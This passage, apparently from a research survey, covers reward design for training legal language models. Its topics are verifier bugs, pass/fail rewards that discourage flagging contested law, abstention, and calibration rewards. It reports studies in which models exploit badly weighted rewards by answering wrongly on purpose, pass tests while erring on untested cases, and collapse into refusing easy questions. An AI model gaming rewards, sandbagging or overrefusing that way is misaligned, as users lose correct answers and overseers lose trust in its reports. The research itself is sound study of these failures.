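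Writing code clearly helped, but the special repair method may not have. GPT-6's first drafts already scored 95%, and ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program as a whole, also reached 100%. With Claude Opus 5.5, ordinary debugging scored 95% and cell-by-cell repair scored 85%. The 2025 figures also include a score of 66%, which isn't possible with 51 returns, because 33 correct would be 64.7% and 34 would be 66.7%. The scores without code fit 50 returns and most of the scores with code fit 40, so the two groups may come from different sets of returns.

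A perfect score also leaves parts of the program untested. The accountants' returns exercised about 73% of the branches, or alternative paths through the code, and the repair returns exercised 44%. One function that Han and colleagues print computes the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers in 2025, the limit is $40,000, less 30% of *modified* adjusted gross income over $500,000, but never below $10,000. The code uses ordinary adjusted gross income, which a comment in the code marks as an approximation. An American abroad with an adjusted gross income of $480,000 might have excluded another $120,000 of foreign earnings. The statute adds those earnings back, for a modified income of $600,000 and a limit of $10,000, but the program would allow $40,000. A return without excluded income would not expose the difference.

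### The $400,000 error in the gold program

Han and colleagues also compared programs with each other. For 50 randomly chosen cells, they asked Claude Code, a programming tool, either to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's function always gave the same result as the gold function or to find an input where they differed. It proved 43 pairs equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of these. One of its functions looked for the date of birth of a taxpayer's spouse under a label that lacked a colon, so it never counted the spouse as over 65.

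In the seventh, the gold program wrongly gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. These numbers match the income levels at which the child tax credit starts to shrink, $400,000 for couples filing jointly and $200,000 for everyone else. If the figure is that threshold, the statute agrees with the instructions and no lawyer would defend the gold program, so the error is a bug under the earlier test for separating bugs from choices.

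Used as a verifier, that gold program would have given Opus 5.5's correct function a reward of 0. One case is too few to estimate how common such errors are, since one error in 50 is compatible with anything from one to about a hundred bad functions among the roughly 1,000 that compute something. Finding the error took a second program written from the same instructions, because code with the wrong figure for widowed taxpayers looks correct on everyone else's return.

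This method would be less conclusive for a contested question. If two programs followed different readings of "limited partner", the tool would help by finding a partner whom they treat differently. But Han and colleagues could settle the $400,000 case by looking at the instructions, and no such document would settle which reading is correct.

### How the proposed legal reward would score a minority reading

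Heydari and Leowald propose training a language model to translate statutes into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A checking program called a *kernel* examines the result. A translation gets full marks if it passes both the kernel's type check, which catches errors such as adding a date to a sum of money, and a set of tests. It gets partial credit if it passes only the type check, and no credit if it fails the type check.

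They also sketch a finer scale with purely illustrative weights. The scale can be applied to the earlier fare rule, "Students and apprentices under 25 pay half fare". Suppose the leading commentary says that the age limit covers only apprentices (reading B), and a minority of lawyers apply it to students too (reading A). The tests come from the commentary and include one in which a student of 30 pays half fare.

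| Check | Weight | Program with reading B | Program with reading A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the type check | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gives one result for every input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passes the tests | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Satisfies general conditions, such as no negative fares | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Follows the structure of the statute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Only the tests distinguish the two readings, so the commentator's opinion decides which one is rewarded. Heydari and Leowald would add a check that translates the program back into ordinary language and compares it with the statute, but both readings should do well on it because both fit the sentence.

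GRPO removes most of the benefit of giving a defensible minority reading a score of 0.6, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose six of eight sampled programs use reading B, which scores 1, and two use the minority reading A, which scores 0.6. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so each B program gets an advantage of +0.58 and each A program −1.73. They would get the same advantages if A had scored 0. Partial credit helps A only while the model still writes a lot of broken code. With two B programs, two A programs and four that fail the type check and score 0, each A program gets +0.47 and each B program +1.41. A's advantage becomes negative as the model learns to write valid programs.

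Heydari and Leowald say that the kernel provides a "perfect reward signal". They contrast it with scores from human raters or a second model, which are noisy and can be exploited by the model being trained. A deterministic kernel never rewards something it cannot certify, so in their view a model cannot game it in that way.

This is a good argument about consistency, since the kernel gives the same program the same score every time, however persuasive its style. But the kernel certifies only that a result follows from the coded rules and that the program passes the tests supplied. Heydari and Leowald concede the specification gap, so "perfect" describes only the checking. A model might also learn to pass the tests but get untested cases wrong, as an incomplete program can with TaxCalcBench.

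Their proposal to generate hundreds of thousands of test inputs by machine would help find crashes and unhandled cases. It would help less with checking correctness, because each input needs an expected result, which has to come from a commentary, an expert or another program.

The design's better defence is to send a case to legal experts when a group of samples has mixed results or the model is highly uncertain. The group with six B programs and two A programs would qualify, so a lawyer might notice that the rule is ambiguous. But in the published design, the experts supply corrections, which then go into the training corpus and the test set. The lawyer would have to choose one reading unless the designers added a way to record both.

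Heydari and Leowald don't claim that a kernel can settle contested judgments. They promise only structural checks for those, such as whether an argument addresses every required factor, and they want the system to flag where judgment is needed. They acknowledge that they have run no benchmark. As evidence that the translation step is feasible, they cite a study in which GPT-4.1 produced valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8% of the time. That figure measures syntactic validity, so a program with either reading of the fare rule would count as valid.

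### Rewarding the answer in exams and judgments

Other researchers have used GRPO to train legal models without encoding any statute. Several of these projects are Chinese, and their gold answers come from exams or courts.

*Unilaw-R1* uses multiple-choice questions, including some from China's National Judicial Examination. The reward is 0.9 for matching the answer key, 0.1 for the right format, and up to 0.2 for legal validity. A language model scores validity by comparing the reasoning with the standard answer. A well-argued response that chose another option could therefore earn only the 0.1 for format.

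The data for the earlier imitation stage also favors the official answers. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 answer the questions and excluded every response that differed from the key. For a tenth of those mismatches, they gave another model the question and the official answer and asked it to explain the answer. A language model then selected the best reasoning for training. The trained model may therefore have learned from justifications for answers that DeepSeek-R1 had not reached on its own. This is harmless if the key is right, and exam questions are presumably written to have one right answer. On a debatable question, it would teach the model to argue for the examiners' view.

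*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* takes its 2.73 million question-and-answer examples on Chinese statutory law from judicial documents. Its main reward depends on the accuracy of the final answer, so it rewards the readings of the courts that decided the cases. Courts have the authority to interpret statutes, but one court's decision may not be the only lawful one. For example, the evaluation includes predicting the fine in a criminal case, where another judge could reasonably have chosen a different amount.

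As with DeonticBench, imitation produced most of the improvement. On the main benchmark, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.641 to 0.767 after imitation and then to 0.779 after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the system drops secondary rewards, such as those for citation format and language style, when they stop improving results, but it always keeps the reward for matching the gold answer.

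Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *LexReward* that the accuracy of the final answer misses too much of what makes a legal response good. They score writing style, coverage of facts and statutes, and the chain of reasoning. Their reward needs no reference answer, so it avoids a coder's fixed reading. But the style score measures how closely a response resembles real Chinese judicial documents, down to sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions. Judgments normally announce a result, so a response that left a question open might score lower, although Cai and colleagues didn't test this. A language model scores coverage and much of the reasoning, so its own reading of a statute can also affect the reward.

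The choice of training texts can favour one reading of a statute before any reward is applied. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, 60% of it legal. The researchers mainly kept legal documents from the past five years and statutes still in force. This reduces the risk of learning repealed law, but it also gives the model fewer examples of how earlier courts and scholars read the provisions that remain. They also had a language model turn commentaries and textbooks into step-by-step reasoning, so the trained model can learn a commentator's reading of a disputed clause as an example of good reasoning.

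The artefacts differ most in who supplied the answer. With a few exceptions, they treat ambiguity by removing it or leaving it unrecorded:

| Artefact | Source of the gold answer | Treatment of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | The researchers' encoding of nine edited tax sections | Edited out of the statutes before coding |
| Dou and colleagues, airline fees | The airline's policy, as the data set's makers applied it | Settled inside the program |
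| Dou and colleagues, eviction law | An existing set of yes/no answers | Conditional answers reduced to yes or no; ambiguous cases removed from the hard set |
| Dou and colleagues, immigration | The agency's own appeals office | Remands counted as accepted; ambiguous cases removed from the hard set |
| Han and colleagues | Tax agencies' instructions, OpenTaxSolver during repair, accountants' returns for testing | Often left to whoever fills in the input cells |
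| Heydari and Leowald (proposal) | Legal commentary, worked examples and expert corrections | Mixed results go to experts; structural checks where judgment is needed |
| *Unilaw-R1* | Exam answer keys | Responses that differ from the key excluded or replaced |
| *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* | Court judgments | The court's result treated as the only correct one |
| Cai and colleagues | None; rules and a language model score the response | No separate score for pointing out a dispute |

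## How pass/fail rewards affect a model's willingness to call a question contested

In 2022, appeals courts were split over how to count violations like Bittner's, and none had settled the question for New York. Suppose a trainer that year asked a model for the maximum penalty on Bittner's facts in New York and took the gold answer from the encoding that counts reports. Of the model's eight responses, five give $50,000 (reading A), two give $2.72 million (reading B), and one flags the split, naming the two courts and giving both figures.

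The verifier passes the five A responses and fails the two B responses and the one that flags the question as contested. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so under GRPO each passing response gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failing response gets about −1.29. A careful New York lawyer would probably have flagged the question too, but training discourages that response as strongly as it discourages each response that gives B, the reading the coder rejected.

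The flag fails only because it doesn't end in a single figure. A response that described the split and then finished with "$50,000" would get +0.77 like the others. But if discussing reading B makes the model more likely to end with B's figure, training would make such discussions rarer too.

The push against each flag also gets stronger as flags become rarer. In a group with seven A responses and one flag, the flag's advantage is −2.65. But training can only act on flags that the model produces. If the model flags the split in 1% of its responses, about 8% of groups of eight will contain a flag, so occasional flagging could last a long time.

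### What experiments found about "I don't know"

The closest experiments concern *abstention*, where the model declines to give an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer as asked, because a fact is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or points out what cannot be answered, so the measure is closer to flagging a question as contested than a count of "I don't know" would be. A small language model classified the responses and was right on 88% of those that people checked.

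Kirichenko and colleagues' best evidence about verifier rewards comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first two stages, imitation of example responses and then preference training, mostly increased abstention where it was appropriate, except on questions with missing context. Abstention fell after the third stage, which was RLVR on maths and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko's team suspects that the clear-cut reward unduly influenced how the model handled uncertain questions. The comparison isolates the RLVR stage, but it covers only one family of models.

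The study's better-known finding is that two "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Those two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, so the drop is only indirect evidence about what a verifier's reward does.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave a definite final answer, as one would expect when the reward depends only on that answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If the same is true of contested law, a trained model may still represent the dispute, and the problem would be getting it to tell the user.

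The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date. They did best on questions with no agreed answer, the category most like contested law, and worse on questions with missing facts or false premises. This is some evidence against the expectation that verifier training will stop models from acknowledging circuit splits.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of the reward more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a rule-based reward and compared how often each model refused unanswerable questions before and after training. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Refusals fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before and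 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refuses unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on grade-school maths | 90% | 85% |
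| Correct on a 2023 maths competition | 57% | 50% |

The second row is the most striking, because the model had seen no unanswerable factual questions in this training. Shi and colleagues conclude that it learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But every answerable test they report is in maths or science, so the results don't rule out that the model also started refusing ordinary factual questions. If it did, the 99% would be much less impressive. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse from the 10% mix and needed 30%.

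### Making wrong answers cost more

A trainer can also change the scoring so that a wrong answer costs more than no answer. Let a correct answer score +1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. If the model's answer has probability *q* of being correct, its expected reward for answering is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

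With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. A pass/fail reward is equivalent to λ = 0, so even a blind guess never scores worse than abstaining.

If the verifier treats the flag in the New York example as an abstention, the advantages become:

| Reward | Reading A (5 responses) | Reading B (2) | Flag (1) |
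|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| λ = 1 | +0.73 | −1.60 | −0.44 |
| λ = 3 | +0.67 | −1.70 | +0.07 |
| λ = 9 | +0.61 | −1.73 | +0.38 |

The flag breaks even at λ = 2.5. This matches the threshold formula, because 2.5/3.5 is five sevenths and five of the seven responses that committed to a figure were correct. But the penalty helps the flag only while the model still gives reading B. Once the model stops giving B, a group of seven A responses and one flag contains no wrong answers to penalise, and the flag gets −2.65 whatever λ is.

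GRPO also weakens the penalty for wrong answers because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that when a group contains only two different rewards, this division removes the size of the gap between them. In a group of five correct and three wrong answers, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. They found that most groups in this kind of training contain only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty rarely affects what the model learns.

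He and colleagues wanted a single model that follows an accuracy target in the user's prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% likely to be right". An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, with almost the same abstention rate at every target. After He and colleagues dropped the division and moderated the largest penalties, the model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the target, but 81% is still nine points below the 90% requested.

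### When a model stops answering altogether

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model refuse too often. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with this kind of reward. The model had to begin each response by choosing whether to answer or refuse. The training mix included enough hard questions that a model would lose points on average if it answered everything.

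The researchers tracked a separate set of 500 questions that the model answered with high accuracy. Before training, the median probability that it would choose to answer one of these was 1.000. Within ten training steps, the median had fallen to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers made the model answer these questions anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

Che and colleagues attribute this to all questions sharing the same model parameters. Penalties on hard questions taught the model to refuse, and the refusals spread to easy ones. Once the model rarely answers, training has almost no correct answers to learn from. Trainers commonly add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull fades at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.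 When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which supports their explanation. A single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

A legal training set with many disputed questions could meet the condition for collapse if the model couldn't predict which reading the coder had chosen. The model might then refuse to apply a tax bracket that nobody disputes. It is unclear how likely this is in practice, because Che and colleagues built their training mix to meet the condition and required the choice at the first word. Other researchers have used such rewards to reduce wrong answers without causing runaway refusal. Che and colleagues reply that those projects used λ = 1 and may have used data on which answering everything does not lose points.

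### Rewarding a stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and also report its confidence. Whoever deploys the model can then hide answers below a chosen level. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed a reward of this type, called *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

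$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier penalty*, which comes from weather forecasting. A correct answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence scores −0.81. A wrong answer stated with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

Under this reward, the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states confidence *c*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1−*c*)² − (1−*p*)*c*², which is largest when *c* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

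Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack evidence. The table also includes results on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is again the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

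| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar questions, where pass/fail training had made calibration slightly worse than no training. But a calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A lawyer who ran such a model twice might get two incompatible readings of a statute, both with high confidence.

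If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared a range of calibration rewards and identified those that a model can exploit this way. Suppose the trainer doubles the Brier penalty and the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being correct. Giving that answer with 40% confidence has an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24, or −0.08, while giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence scores 0, which is higher. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty is safe up to the weight Damani and colleagues used, and they show that models trained with exploitable rewards can learn to answer wrongly on purpose on some questions in practical data sets.

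Che and colleagues would lower the penalty's weight a little further. At the weight Damani and colleagues use, the expected reward *p*² has zero slope at *p* = 0, so a model that is always wrong and always admits it has no incentive to improve.

Some of the safe rewards penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and Tan and colleagues found that models trained on them tended to lean towards underconfidence. Someone training a legal model might well prefer such a reward. But the model would still be expressing doubt about whether its answer matched the gold answer, which on a contested question differs from doubt about the law.

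### Calibrated to the coder or to the courts

Suppose courts that have considered a provision divide 60/40 in favour of reading A, and nothing in the facts shows which way the next court will go. A coder writes A into the encoding, so A is the gold answer every time. A model trained with RLCR answers A and can state any confidence it likes:

| Source of the gold answer | Reward for A at 60% confidence | Reward for A at 100% confidence |
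|---|---|---|
| The encoding, always A | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Court rulings, A in 60% of cases | 0.36 on average | 0.20 on average |

A model scored against court rulings does best by stating 60% confidence in answer A, while one scored against the encoding does best by stating 100%, because A is the gold answer every time. A model that learns to state 100% is perfectly calibrated only to the coder's reading, but a user who sees "100% confident" will probably take it as a statement about the law.

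The same problem affects the penalty for wrong answers. The *q* in the threshold formula is the probability of matching the gold answer. If the model has learned that the coder always picks A, *q* is 1 and answering beats abstaining at any λ. A larger penalty teaches the model to abstain where the coder is hard to predict, which may not be where the law is contested. A coder who always follows the IRS's instructions is easy to predict even on the most disputed provisions, while erratic bugs in the code for ordinary tax brackets would teach the model to abstain on settled arithmetic.

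In the French Civil Code benchmark, the adjudicator said yes to only about 7% of the pairs on which the two annotators, both trained lawyers, disagreed. A model perfectly calibrated to those gold answers would report about 7% confidence in "yes" on average for these pairs, even though one of the two lawyers had said yes to each.

Research on calibration rewards tends to assume that questions have settled answers, which is reasonable for maths. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has "a deterministic and well-defined set of correct answers". Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that once the model has answered, the result of the check is fixed, so the objective probability of passing is either 0 or 1. The only remaining uncertainty is the model's ignorance of the gold answer. Knowing more maths removes that ignorance in a maths problem, but on a contested legal question,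 knowing more about the coder's habits would remove it just as well, without the model learning anything about the law.

A model could still be unsure about questions it has never seen, since it would not know which reading the coder had chosen for them. Its stated confidence might then fall to 60% and look like doubt about what the law means. But if one team coded many statutes and usually followed agency guidance, a model trained on enough of those statutes could learn that habit and become confident about new provisions too. The reward favours this, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

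Court rulings are also an imperfect standard, because courts can disagree. For Texas in 2022, a model should have been nearly certain that the next trial court would choose reading B, but much less certain that the Supreme Court would, and the Supreme Court chose A. A confidence of 60% has a definite meaning only if the model also states which court it is predicting and when. Trainers could take gold answers from dated rulings or use a verifier that accepts more than one reading, but adding a confidence score to a single fixed encoding does neither.

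### Contradictions in tax cases

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested current models on a related problem, using 91 cases from SARA, the collection built on simplified tax sections. They created 78 defective cases by removing a number that the calculation needs, such as Alice's income, and another 108 by adding a sentence that contradicts a stated fact, so that, for example, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately in the same year.

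Each model received the statute and the facts, and had to return either a dollar amount or *null* if the facts did not determine the answer. In a separate call, the researchers gave the same model the same case and asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. These are the results for the four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases:

| Model | Abstains when a number is missing | Abstains on a contradiction | Reports the contradiction when asked to check |
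|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 1% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 0% | 83% |

When the four models solved a contradictory case, they mostly returned the amount that would have been correct without the added sentence. In the case of Alice and Bob, GPT-5 mini answered $6,621 without mentioning a problem. When asked to check the same text, it reported that the couple could not file both jointly and separately.

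Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two calls, replacing the model's answer with *null* whenever the check reported a contradiction. With this change, all six models they tested abstained on 71% to 83% of the contradictions. Accuracy on ordinary cases fell by at most about five percentage points. Comparing three attempts at each case worked much less well, since the attempts disagreed on only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. (Four of the six models ran at a setting that suppresses random variation, which puts this method at a disadvantage.) Heydari and Leowald's plan to send a question to experts when a model's attempts disagree could therefore miss many problems that the model would report if asked directly.

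The study involved no training, so it can't show whether RLVR caused the behaviour. It also tested contradictions in the facts, whereas a circuit split is a conflict over the rule. The cases about dependants come closest to a legal question. In these, the original text mentions a child and the added sentence says there are no dependants. Both can be true in law, because a child counts as a dependant only after passing tests of age and support. The four models reported these conflicts only 30% to 59% of the time, compared with at least 95% for conflicts about filing status. Sadowski and Chudziak think the models were partly right not to call them contradictions. But the check offered only three labels, for a sound case, a missing fact and a contradiction, so a model couldn't report that the answer depended on a legal test.

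### From unanswerable maths to contested law

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a model flags legal questions as contested before and after training on coded law. Shi and colleagues list legal questions among the areas where their findings need testing. The training run in *DeonticBench* could not have revealed a drop in flagging, because its scoring didn't separate abstentions from wrong labels.

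Pass/fail rewards may have a similar effect in law, because neither a maths verifier nor an encoded statute gives credit for leaving a question open, and abstention fell in both experiments that isolated the reward stage. The size of the effect is less clear. An unanswerable maths problem usually lacks a number needed to solve it, so "I don't know" is a complete response, but a partner who asks whether she owes self-employment tax needs to hear which tests the courts apply and how she would fare under each. A model could become less willing to reply "I don't know" and still be able to explain this.

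Current models also seem to retain the ability to recognize contested questions, since those that Zheng and colleagues tested answered "hard to say" more often where legal annotators disagreed. Developers probably used a good deal of reinforcement learning to train several of those models, but none of that training is known to have rewarded a single reading of a disputed statute thousands of times, which is the case at issue here.

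Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could pair settled and contested questions about similar provisions, let the model answer in free text, and have lawyers count how often it flags each kind as contested, before and after training on an encoding of the law. The settled questions matter because a model that flags everything is no more informative than one that flags nothing. Comparing the model with a second copy trained only on the settled questions would show whether rewarding one side of a dispute reduces flagging of contested questions more than ordinary pass/fail training does.

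### Teaching or prompting the model to flag

Defenders of verifier training can reply that it doesn't have to be what teaches a model to flag contested questions. A trainer could use the encoded law to teach calculation and use separate training to teach flagging, or a developer could instruct the finished model to mention disputes.

The 10% mix of unanswerable problems is good evidence that separate teaching can work. The order of training probably matters, since Tülu 3's abstention rose in earlier stages and then fell in the reward stage. Shi and colleagues avoided this by putting their unanswerable problems into the reward stage. Someone also has to mark which questions deserve a flag, which is harder. Even in maths, when two of the researchers reviewed 300 altered problems from each of two models to decide whether they were really unanswerable, they reached a kappa of only 0.52. In law,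 the coder may not know that there is anything to mark, as happened with "undue hardship" in the bankruptcy experiment.

The results on prompting are mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an instruction describing when to abstain increased appropriate abstention without much unnecessary refusal, although they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. When Damani and colleagues told their model trained on pass/fail rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. These findings are compatible because getting a model to mention doubt is easier than getting it to state the right amount. Mentioning doubt may be enough to flag a circuit split.

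A second call like Sadowski and Chudziak's looks more promising, because it needs no retraining and doesn't depend on what the first answer contained. After every answer, a developer could ask the model whether courts or agencies disagree about any rule it applied. But in the tax study, models asked to check the facts of complete and consistent cases reported a missing fact 80% of the time, usually because a strict reader could have asked for one more detail. The combined method worked only because it ignored those reports and acted on contradictions alone. Lawyers can find something arguable in most provisions, so a model asked about legal disputes might report one nearly every time. The developer would have to decide how serious a disagreement must be before the user hears about it, for instance by requiring two conflicting appeals court rulings. That rule would have missed the dispute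 over foreign account reports until the second appeals court ruled.

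## How firmly a rewarded reading holds and what replacing it costs

Courts eventually settle some contested questions, and they may reject the coder's reading. The encoding is then fairly easy to correct, but a model trained on it may keep giving the old answer. How hard that is to undo depends partly on whether training left the model still giving the other reading occasionally or hardly ever.

### How training concentrates probability

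At each point in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy formula that Xu and colleagues applied to judges' votes extends to these probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes *entropy collapse*, a sharp fall in entropy during RLVR that concentrates probability on a limited set of tokens. The main cause is tokens with positive advantages, those in responses that scored above their group's average. In a run graded by an encoded statute, these would include the tokens that state the coder's reading. More severe collapse was also associated with worse calibration.

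However, the reward has less effect as the losing reading becomes rare, because groups of responses with equal rewards don't change the model. If A is the gold answer and the model gives reading B in only 0.1% of its responses, over 99% of groups of eight will contain only A. Heydari and Leowald would discard groups in which every program passes, so their pipeline would mostly stop training on such a question while the model could still give B. Training on other questions that use reading A could make B even rarer.

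A fall in a model's entropy may mean that it makes fewer errors, uses less redundant wording, or has lost some valuable correct solutions, according to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026). Average entropy can't distinguish between these. In maths, a researcher can check whether the lost solutions were correct. But under a verifier built on reading A, the loss of another defensible reading would appear as an improvement in accuracy.

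*Revisiting Entropy* also found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, so collapse is not inevitable. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, weighted tokens by their estimated effect on entropy. They report less collapse and better results than competing methods on six maths and three coding benchmarks. Preserving entropy might not protect a minority reading, though, because a model can vary its wording and intermediate steps and still reach the same legal conclusion every time.

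### Rare or gone

Researchers measure what a model can still produce with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises Yue and colleagues (2025) as finding that RLVR can raise pass@1, while the base model without RLVR does better on pass@*k* when *k* is large. This suggests that RLVR makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach, but worse at finding less likely solutions.

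Wen and colleagues (2026) do not accept that training narrows a model in this way. They hold that RLVR encourages correct reasoning in base models. Pass@k also counts a right answer however the model reached it. On a yes/no question, random guessing will produce at least one right answer in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. A base model's lead at large *k* could therefore come partly from luck, especially on questions like the eviction tasks in DeonticBench.

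For a legal reading, it would be useful to measure how often the losing answer still appears. Suppose training cut the losing reading, B, from 30% of responses to 0.1%. A user who asked once would almost never see it, but a researcher who drew 1,000 samples would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. No one seems to have published this count for a contested statute. The results from maths make it more likely that B is rare than gone, because once B stops appearing in training, the reward can do little to reduce it further.

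### Whether a prompt can override the habit

If the model can still produce reading B, a developer might bring it back by describing the new ruling in the prompt. The closest evidence comes from *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024 to test which version of a statute models apply. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law generally still governs disputes about earlier events. Half the judgments applied the old law and half the new.

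Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied and in which version. They scored each answer on how well its provisions matched those the court had cited, with 1 being a perfect match. In reasoning mode, every model scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. In 69% to 94% of the errors, the model cited the Civil Code where the older law governed.

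The models mostly knew the law they failed to apply. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing a version.

The old-law scores improved when the models were given a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied to them retroactively. The reminder didn't specify which version to apply. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about 0.14 to about 0.49, and GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, went from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 0.02 to 0.11. Without the reminder, more reasoning effort made little difference for Gemini and Claude.

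Huang and colleagues then measured entropy in four open models where their reasoning discussed versions of the law. With a fuller hint that also explained the rules, Qwen3-30B's score rose from 0.02 to 0.45 and its entropy from about 0.32 to 0.46. This fits the idea that the hint reopened a choice the model had treated as settled, though Huang and colleagues caution that entropy doesn't show whether a model considered more alternatives.

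So a strong default can keep a model from using legal knowledge it has, and a prompt can partly correct this. But the default in this study was a preference for newer law, and Huang and colleagues don't know whether reinforcement learning contributed to it. A reading that a verifier had rewarded thousands of times might be harder to change. A new ruling gives the model the actual rule, though, which helps much more than a reminder to check dates.

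The model also has to understand what the ruling did. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later opinion explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The models received the full text of the later opinion, and half of these opinions were longer than about 17,600 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named every overruled case for 73% of the pairs. When asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 answered yes for 75% of the pairs and wrongly answered no for 55 of them.

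Those models are more than a year old, so the exact figures matter less now. The right answer to the direct question was also always "yes", so a model could have scored 100% by assuming that every later case overruled the earlier one. Still, a developer would be wise to state the new rule in a sentence or two rather than rely on a model to extract it from the opinion.

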